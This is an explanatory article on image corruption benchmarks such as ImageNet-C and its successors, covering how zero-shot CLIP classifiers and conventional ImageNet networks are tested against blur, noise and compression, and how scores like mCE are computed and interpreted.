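# Image corruption benchmarks as tests of zero-shot classifier robustness

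## Zero-shot classifiers and the two kinds of distribution shift

Image corruption benchmarks are test sets for computer models that recognise what a photograph shows. Researchers take photographs with known labels, damage them with blur, noise, pixelation, JPEG compression or similar effects, and measure how far a model's accuracy falls. They test both models trained on labelled photographs and vision-language models such as CLIP, which are trained on images and their captions and can sort photographs into categories without any labelled examples of the task. The damaged photographs stand in for the many kinds of image a model will be given in use that differ from its training images. The main question is whether a model that stays accurate on damaged photographs also stays accurate on new photographs, unusual viewpoints or drawings.

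### Image classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a list of classes. The usual measure of its quality is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the class it ranks first is the correct one. Top-1 error is the remaining share, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), write for a test set $S$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$ as

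$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y].$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A classifier that labels 38,000 of 50,000 images correctly has a top-1 accuracy of 76% and a top-1 error of 24%. Some papers also give the top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the proportion of images whose correct class is not among the model's five highest-ranked classes. "Accuracy" without a qualifier normally means top-1 accuracy.

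Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that crowd workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. A 1,000-class subset became the field's standard benchmark through an annual competition that began in 2010. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that every group trained on the same images and the organisers scored every entry on the same held-out set, until they retired the classification track in 2017, when the winning top-5 error was below 2.5%. According to ImageNet's website, the subset contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images and loosely call these the test set.

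Clean accuracy is accuracy on the original, uncorrupted images. Even these have lost some detail to JPEG compression, because ImageNet distributes all its images as JPEG files.

### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

A conventional ImageNet model has 1,000 outputs, one for each class. To use it for another task, a developer has to collect labelled images, add a new output layer and train the model again. OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in 2021 to avoid this. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, describes the training task as picking out which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text had accompanied a given image on the internet. Through this task, the encoders learned to place the embeddings of an image and a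 fitting description close together in a shared space.

Zero-shot classification uses that closeness directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, sets out the procedure, and Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, give it in compact notation. It runs as follows:

1. Write a prompt for every class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class name]".
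2. Pass each prompt through the text encoder and scale the result to length 1. This gives one text vector $\mathbf{t}_c$ for each class $c$.
3. Pass the image through the image encoder and scale the result to length 1. This gives the image vector $\mathbf{z}$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{z}$ and every $\mathbf{t}_c$. For vectors of length 1 this is simply the dot product $\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{t}_c$.
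5. Choose the class with the highest similarity.

If probabilities are useful, a softmax function converts the similarities into numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{t}_c / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{t}_k / \tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the probabilities separate. It never changes which class comes first.

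Steps 1 and 2 do not use the image, so a user can run them once for a given list of classes and reuse the text vectors for every photograph. Many evaluations replace the single template with an ensemble of 80, including "a bad photo of a [class name]" and "a photo of many [class name]", and average the text vectors for each class.

"Zero-shot" means that the model receives no labelled examples of the task, though its training data may include similar pictures. A model asked to recognise dogs, for example, may have been trained on many web images of dogs with captions that mention them. A linear probe, a common alternative, uses labelled images to train a linear classifier on top of a frozen image encoder, so it is not zero-shot even when the encoder comes from CLIP.

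Suppose that the classes are dog, cat and car, and that the photograph shows a dog. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Original photograph | Slightly darkened | Heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| "a photo of a car" | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Predicted class | dog | dog | cat |

Darkening the photograph lowers its similarity to "dog", but "dog" still has the highest similarity, so the prediction counts as correct. Heavy blur lowers the similarity to "dog" further, to 0.01 below that of "cat", so the prediction changes to "cat". With a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 98% for the original photograph, and gives "cat" about 73% and "dog" about 27% for the blurred one.

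The three text vectors are the same in every column. Only $\mathbf{z}$ has moved. The lead of dog over cat is $\mathbf{z}^\top(\mathbf{t}_{dog} - \mathbf{t}_{cat})$, which is 0.04 for the original photograph. If the damage turns $\mathbf{z}$ into $\mathbf{z}'$, the new lead is

$$0.04 + (\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})^\top(\mathbf{t}_{dog} - \mathbf{t}_{cat}),$$

and cat overtakes dog when the second term falls below −0.04. In the blurred column it is −0.05. A large movement of the image vector is harmless if it leaves the differences between classes intact, and a small one can change the label if the lead was narrow to begin with. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a photograph has 999 rival descriptions, and a single one that moves ahead is enough to make the prediction wrong.

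Conventional classifiers work in much the same way at this last step. Their output weights take the place of the text vectors and also stay fixed while the image changes. These weights are learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, whereas a zero-shot classifier's weights come from the text encoder.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

Researchers measure a model's error on a limited set of test images and assume that it will do about as well on future images from the same source. Chance adds little uncertainty to this estimate if the test set is large enough. Recht and colleagues calculate that 10,000 images are enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point, at 95% confidence. The estimate is much less reliable when the future images come from a different source. A difference between the training data and the test data is called a distribution shift, and images unlike the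 training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, sort shifts by how the test images were produced. A synthetic shift involves modifying existing images to test robustness, for example by blurring them. A natural shift relies only on unmodified images, collected differently from the training images. A sharp photograph to which a program has added motion blur is therefore synthetic, even if a viewer could not tell it from a photograph blurred by camera movement, which is an unmodified image. Adachi and colleagues use the term "domain shift" for what Taori and colleagues call natural shift.

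Corruptions are synthetic shifts made by an algorithm that degrades the image without using any information about the classifier being tested. Benchmarks usually apply each corruption at several severity levels, most often numbered 1 to 5. The best-known of these benchmarks, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images.

Adversarial perturbations are also synthetic, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, draw a firm line between the two: corruption robustness is average-case accuracy over degradations chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy under small changes tailored to it. For a set of corruptions $C$, they define corruption robustness as

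$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right],$$

the probability of a correct label on a corrupted image, averaged over the corruptions. Ideally, each corruption would count in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. The adversarial measure has no such average. It takes the perturbation that does the most harm among all those below a size limit, however rarely that pattern of pixels would arise by accident.

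### Five natural test sets

Five test sets supply most of the natural shifts in this research. They depart from the original photographs in quite different ways.

ImageNetV2 is the closest to the original ImageNet. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs by repeating ImageNet's procedure as exactly as they could. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images with similar upload dates and paid online workers to check the labels.

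ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changes how objects appear. Paid workers took its 50,000 photographs in their own homes, following instructions that randomised the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-R uses renditions of objects instead of ordinary photos of real ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's annotators, by contrast, had instructions to accept only photos.

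Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. They collected the sketches through image searches for "sketch of" each class name, and where fewer than 50 remained after manual cleaning, they added flipped and rotated copies.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified images from 200 classes that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong. "Adversarial" in the title refers to this selection.

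Comparing scores across these sets requires care. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover only part of ImageNet's class list, and choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Taori and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on each such set with accuracy on ImageNet images from the same classes. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two are not independent tests. Because of how its images were filtered, ImageNet-A partly reflects the weaknesses of one network, which a very different model may not share.

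All five are shifts away from ImageNet's photographs, but not always away from what a given model has learned. A cartoon of a lighthouse is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but it may be ordinary for CLIP, since the web is full of captioned cartoons. Blurred and heavily compressed pictures may also be ordinary for CLIP.

### Why corruption tests are attractive, and what they leave open

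Corruption tests take little labour to build. A short program can turn 50,000 labelled photographs into 50,000 blurred ones, and nobody has to label them again, because a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. At extreme settings the label may no longer be useful, because the blur may leave nothing that a person could recognise. Natural test sets take far more labour. Graduate students put ImageNet-A together by hand over several months. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 images, of which 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 reached a shortlist and 80 were finally selected.

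The other advantage of corruption benchmarks is control. The experimenter knows exactly what has changed, can raise the severity step by step, and can compare a model's predictions on the same photograph before and after it is corrupted. This is rarely possible with natural test sets. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues object that existing sets vary the time, camera, location and other factors at once and in unspecified ways, which makes it hard to tell why a model's accuracy fell.

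However, the same control limits what a corruption test covers. Blur, noise and compression change the pixels but not the object, its pose or its background. Natural shifts can change any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of cows, which tend to appear in photographs with green pasture, so a model may learn to predict "cow" from the pasture. Such a model could do well under moderate blur, since a blurred pasture is still green, but fail on a sharp photograph of a cow on a beach. Conversely, a model that recognises a cow in a line drawing may depend on crisp outlines, which noise and blur destroy.

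There is also reason to expect some connection between the two kinds of shift. Wang and colleagues start from the observation that many networks rely more on local texture and colour than on overall shape. Blur removes fine texture, noise covers it, and sketches have little of it. Training a network to rely more on shape might therefore help with all three, though it would not obviously help with unfamiliar backgrounds.

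Such arguments can go either way, so the link has to be measured, and how to measure it depends on what "predict" means. It may mean that the models with the highest accuracy on corrupted images also have the highest accuracy on natural test sets, or that a change to one model, such as adding noisy images to its training data, raises both accuracies. Different models can rank the same way on both even if such a change improves only one. Rankings are also hard to interpret because a generally better classifier tends to make fewer mistakes on every kind of image. Taori and colleagues address this with effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what would be expected from its accuracy on the standard test set.

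## ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions at five severities

Several research groups had tested neural networks on blurred or noisy photographs before 2019, but each chose its own effects and strengths, which made the results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a shared test, partly so that researchers could not report only the corruptions on which their own model did well. It has fifteen types of corruption at five severity levels, or 75 settings in all. Applying each setting to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images gives 3.75 million test images. The corruption functions work on images of 224 by 224 pixels, according to the code package's PyPI page, *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*.

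### The four families

The fifteen types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The table below lists the real conditions that Hendrycks and Dietterich name, and its last column summarises the code in YAMLE, a software library that adapts their released program to several image sizes.

| Family | Corruption | Real condition | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random amount to every colour value |
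| Noise | Shot noise | The discrete nature of light | Replaces every colour value with a random count that averages to the original |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets a random share of colour values to zero or maximum |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A camera out of focus | Averages each pixel with its neighbours inside a disk |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | Frosted windows or panels | Blurs slightly, swaps nearby pixels at random, blurs again |
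| Blur | Motion blur | A quickly moving camera | Smears the image along a line at a random angle |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera moving rapidly towards an object | Averages the image with enlarged copies of itself |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | Whitens the image and adds streaks of random flakes |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Blends in part of a picture of frost |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern |
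| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | Raises the brightness of every pixel by the same amount |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting conditions and the object's colour | Moves every colour value towards the image's average |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | None named | Shifts the image and stretches or contracts small regions |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again |
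| Digital | JPEG compression | Lossy file compression | Saves the image as a low-quality JPEG and reopens it |

Real fog and camera shake vary even at a fixed intensity, so the program that creates ImageNet-C generates a new cloud pattern for each foggy image and picks a new angle for each motion-blurred one.

The simulated corruptions vary in how realistic they are. JPEG compression and pixelation are exact, since the program performs the same operations that damage images on phones and websites. The fog is much less accurate. Real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby dog, but the program has no information about distance and covers both equally with its cloud pattern. The program also blurs the whole picture equally to imitate defocus, although real defocus depends on lens aperture and depth, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image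 Degradation Robustness Evaluation*.

### How defocus blur, pixelation and JPEG compression work

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a small disk. To imitate this, the program builds a disk-shaped set of weights $k$ and replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} k(u,v)\, x(i+u,\, j+v).$$

Here $x(i,j)$ is the original colour value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $x'(i,j)$ is the blurred one. The weights are equal inside a disk of radius $r$ and zero outside it, and they add up to 1. The program then softens the edge of the disk with a small Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ and runs the calculation separately for red, green and blue. A disk of radius 3 covers 29 pixels, and one of radius 10 covers 317.

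Pixelation has one parameter, $c$. The program shrinks the image to a fraction $c$ of its width and height, giving each new pixel the average colour of the area it replaces. It then enlarges the image to its original size without smoothing, which leaves visible blocks. With $c = 0.25$, every block of 4 by 4 pixels has one colour.

For JPEG compression, the program saves the image at a quality setting $q$ and reopens the file. A JPEG encoder divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality the rounding is coarse, so faint, fine patterns disappear and the borders between blocks may become visible.

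Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a test set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. YAMLE contains the values for both benchmarks. Defocus blur has separate rows for $r$ and $\sigma$, both in pixels.

| Corruption | Benchmark | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, radius ($r$) | ImageNet-C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
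| Defocus blur, radius ($r$) | CIFAR-10-C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defocus blur, softening ($\sigma$) | ImageNet-C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defocus blur, softening ($\sigma$) | CIFAR-10-C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation ($c$) | ImageNet-C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Pixelation ($c$) | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| JPEG compression ($q$) | ImageNet-C | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
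| JPEG compression ($q$) | CIFAR-10-C | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

For pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, even level 1 of ImageNet-C uses a stronger setting than level 5 of CIFAR-10-C. At level 3, pixelation reduces an ImageNet image to 89 by 89 pixels, about 16% of the original count, and a CIFAR-10 image to 27 by 27, about 71%. JPEG quality at that level is 15 in ImageNet-C and 58 in CIFAR-10-C, which makes the rounding about four times as coarse in ImageNet-C with the usual encoder. The level 3 defocus disk averages over 113 pixels in ImageNet-C. In CIFAR-10-C its radius is 0.5 and it covers only one pixel, so all the blur comes from the softening step, which leaves about 45% of the weight on the original pixel.

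Some of this difference is reasonable, because a small picture has less detail to lose. An ImageNet image at the highest level of pixelation still has 56 by 56 distinct blocks, about three times the number of pixels in an undamaged CIFAR-10 image. At level 5, the defocus disks in both benchmarks span about 9% of the picture's width. But image size does not account for all of the difference. At level 3, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 in ImageNet-C and 0.08 in CIFAR-10-C, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

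Image size also affects conclusions about models. In an earlier version of their work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger images.

### What a severity level measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich use several levels because corruptions vary in intensity in the world, and describe the range as running from negligible to "pulverizing". They do not explain how they chose the values for each level. They mention no study in which people rated the images, no target for image quality at each level, and no data on how strong these effects usually are in real photographs. KADID-10k, an image-quality dataset, also has five levels, but its makers adjusted them by hand until quality fell in roughly even steps, as *DistortBench* (2026) describes.

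Becker and colleagues have since measured how much each ImageNet-C setting changes an image. They applied the corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object detection dataset, and compared each damaged image with its original. They measured the difference partly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared difference between pixels in decibels. A lower PSNR means more damage, and a drop of 10 decibels means a tenfold increase in the average squared difference.

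| PSNR in decibels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Pixelation | 27.7 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.5 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

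At level 3, Gaussian noise produces roughly twelve times the squared pixel error of JPEG compression. The strongest JPEG setting changes the pixels only about as much as the mildest defocus blur. The steps within a single corruption are also uneven, with pixelation losing 2.3 decibels between levels 2 and 3 but only 0.4 between levels 3 and 4.

Elastic transformation changes the pixels far more at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. The parameters in YAMLE suggest why. Before warping the image, the program shifts its reference points by up to 10% of the image's width at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but by no more than 2% at levels 3 to 5. Shifting a whole picture sideways changes almost every pixel, but the object stays easy to recognise.

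Pixel error is therefore a poor guide to how hard an image is to classify, and Becker and colleagues warn against using it as one. Measured by PSNR, brightness changes do slightly more damage than Gaussian noise at every level. Yet AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich use as their baseline, has an average error of 56.5% under brightness changes and 88.6% under Gaussian noise. Becker and colleagues also use LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network and is meant to reflect perceived difference. JPEG compression at level 5 is close to defocus blur at level 3 by LPIPS, but close to defocus blur at level 1 by PSNR.

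*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's image representations, omits severity level 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

"Accuracy at severity 3" therefore has a clear meaning only if the corruption and benchmark are specified. It is safe to compare two models on the same images, but much less safe to conclude that a model handles blur better than compression because its accuracy at severity 3 is higher for blur.

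### Training rules and file format

ImageNet-C is meant to test how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. People adapt easily to a new photo filter, for example, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know whether classifiers can do something similar. They cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not make it robust to other types. A model trained on the fifteen test corruptions could therefore score well without becoming more robust in general.

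The 2018 version prohibited training on any of the 75 settings. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did so. Both versions allow additional training data, and the later one explicitly permits ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. The line between permitted and discouraged training is unclear, since uniform noise looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

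Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra corruption per family for tuning methods before the final test. These validation corruptions are speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels; Gaussian blur; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens; and saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker. They do not count towards the standard score. Some later studies, including one by Becker and colleagues, use all nineteen corruptions, and averages over nineteen are not directly comparable with averages over fifteen.

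The file format of ImageNet-C can change a model's measured accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The alternative is to corrupt each image in memory during the test, without saving it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the two methods. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise correctly classified 57% of images at the highest level of Gaussian noise with the noise added in memory, but only 10% on the released files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Accuracy probably fell because the network had learned to ignore noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that pattern.

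The image format can also change whether a training method appears to help. Training on noisy images raised average accuracy across the five levels of Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files. For the contrast corruption at level 3, the same training lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 47.6% in memory but raised it from 42.0% to 42.4% on the files. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files store uncompressed pixel values.

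Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend using the released JPEG files so that every model receives identical images, according to the project's instructions as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*. Taori and colleagues treat the two versions as separate types of corruption in their experiments.

### Corruption error and mCE

A model tested on ImageNet-C has 75 error rates, one for each setting. Hendrycks and Dietterich condense these into a single number in two steps. First they add up the model's top-1 errors over the five levels of a corruption and divide by the sum for AlexNet. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

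$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average over the fifteen test corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c^f.$$

Both are usually written as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The division compensates for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Any other model could have served as the baseline. The unweighted average counts snow and JPEG compression equally, even if a classifier is used on compressed images far more often than on snowy ones.

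The mCE is a ratio of error rates, but it is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but gets about 61% of the images wrong. The second figure comes from multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's average error for that corruption, then taking the mean.

The mCE also rewards low clean error. To measure only the damage that corruption adds, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

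$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the fifteen corruptions. The published formula lacks the inner brackets, but the published values fit only a formula that subtracts the clean error at every severity level.

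VGG-11, a network from 2014, provides a useful example. Its clean error is 31.0%, well below AlexNet's 43.5%. On pixelated images, AlexNet's error averages 71.8% over the five levels, and VGG-11 has a corruption error of 107. Its own average error is therefore about $1.07 \times 71.8\% = 76.8\%$. The better classifier of clean photographs is the worse classifier of pixelated ones. The relative corruption error makes the contrast sharper:

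$$\frac{76.8 - 31.0}{71.8 - 43.5} = \frac{45.8}{28.3} \approx 1.62.$$

The published value is 161, and the small difference comes from rounding. Pixelation lowers VGG-11's accuracy by about 46 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 28.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

The networks in the 2019 comparison are now of historical interest, but the pattern in their scores shaped much of the later debate. All were trained only on clean ImageNet images. Each of the last three columns gives the corruption error for one corruption.

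| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Defocus | Pixelation | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 100 | 109 | 134 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 92 | 107 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 89 | 102 | 94 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 84 | 80 | 85 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 75 | 77 | 77 |

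Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, a large improvement on corrupted images. Relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105, because corruption increases ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, AlexNet's error rises about 35 points, from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's rises about 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%.

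Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that several years of progress in network design had barely changed corruption robustness itself, and that mCE improved mostly because general accuracy did. Researchers later designed effective robustness to separate gains in robustness from gains in accuracy.

The relative mCE has its own weaknesses. An accurate model has more accuracy to lose. If a corruption were so strong that both networks got every image wrong, ResNet-50 would lose 76.1 points and AlexNet 56.5, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 135 even though the two perform equally badly. The measure also gives great weight to corruptions that AlexNet tolerates well. AlexNet loses only 17 points to JPEG compression, so losing five points more than AlexNet raises a model's relative corruption error by about 29. The same five points add only about 10 for impulse noise, where AlexNet loses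 49 points. This weighting is how SqueezeNet, a very small network, reaches 229 on JPEG compression. The relative mCE is good evidence that ResNet-50 did not degrade much more gracefully than AlexNet, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Clean accuracy did not fully determine corruption scores even in 2019. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 have almost the same clean error, but their average errors on pixelated images are about 57% and 77%. DenseNet-121, a network with more connections between its layers, has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-101, a large network, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. The finding of almost no progress therefore applies to the networks from AlexNet to ResNet, and some later designs lost less accuracy under corruption.

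### Attempts to lower the score

Changing the training or the input can also lower the mCE, but some changes help with one corruption and harm another. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard noise-removal algorithm to images before passing them to ResNet-50. This improved results on noisy images but raised the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the algorithm removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Evening out local contrast before classification reduced the mCE to 74.5. Training on copies of ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which discourages a network from relying on texture, reduced it to 69.3.

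Average accuracy can hide large losses on individual corruptions. In a CIFAR-10-C experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, training with mild Gaussian noise raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 76.3% to 81.2%. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 91.8% on shot noise but fell from 92.2% to 58.9% on low-contrast images. Someone planning to use that model in fog or at dusk would want to see the separate scores.

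Later work reduced ResNet-50's mCE considerably further. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reports an mCE of 65.8 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of labelled images. The best score on the leaderboard that Ecosyste.ms reproduces is 53.6, from a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two data augmentation methods that alter training images in varied ways. That model's clean error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the 23.85% of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same list, so its lower mCE must come from better handling of the corruptions rather than better general accuracy.

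### ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a model's predictions stay stable under very small changes. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts with a clean image and applies one of ten kinds of change, such as slight noise, rotation, tilting or a slide of one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For most sequences this compares each frame $x_j$ with the one before it, $\mathbb{P}(f(x_j) \neq f(x_{j-1}))$, but for noise it compares each frame with the clean image. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten changes is the mean flip rate. When an object gradually changed in size, ResNet-18 switched its prediction at 15.6% of steps and AlexNet at 23.5%, which gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. ResNet-50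 had a mean flip rate of 58.0%, which AugMix later reduced to 37.4%. The calculation ignores the correct label, so a model that classifies a dog as a cat in every frame gets a perfect score on that sequence. VGG networks did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C, but some were at least as stable on ImageNet-P.

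## Corruption sets built after ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C's weaknesses became clearer as more researchers used it. Training on similar corruptions can lower error rates on the benchmark. Its corruptions do not vary with an object's distance from the camera. Its summary score averages results on mild and severe corruptions, and it uses the same fifteen corruptions whether a classifier is meant for street scenes or X-rays. Four later test sets each address one of these problems.

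### ImageNet-C-bar

ImageNet-C's rules permit training on distortions that look much like its test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated how much this resemblance helps. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained each network on one type of image change and tested it on motion blur, which none of the training included. Training on geometric changes, such as shifting the image, lowered the error considerably, but training on colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look much like motion blur.

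To measure resemblance, they describe every image transformation by its average effect on a trained network. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the values in the network's last hidden layer for an image $x$. A transformation $t$ then has the feature vector

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right].$$

Transformations that disturb images in similar ways have vectors that lie close together. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is

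$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the transformations that the scheme produces. It is the distance from the average version of the corruption to the single closest training transformation.

The formula takes a minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. The distance between the average training transformation and the average corruption would have wrongly predicted a gradual loss of accuracy, because that distance rose steadily as the share of noise fell.

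They then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. Networks trained on transformations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it, and the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness, so distance poorly predicts error on some very ordinary corruptions.

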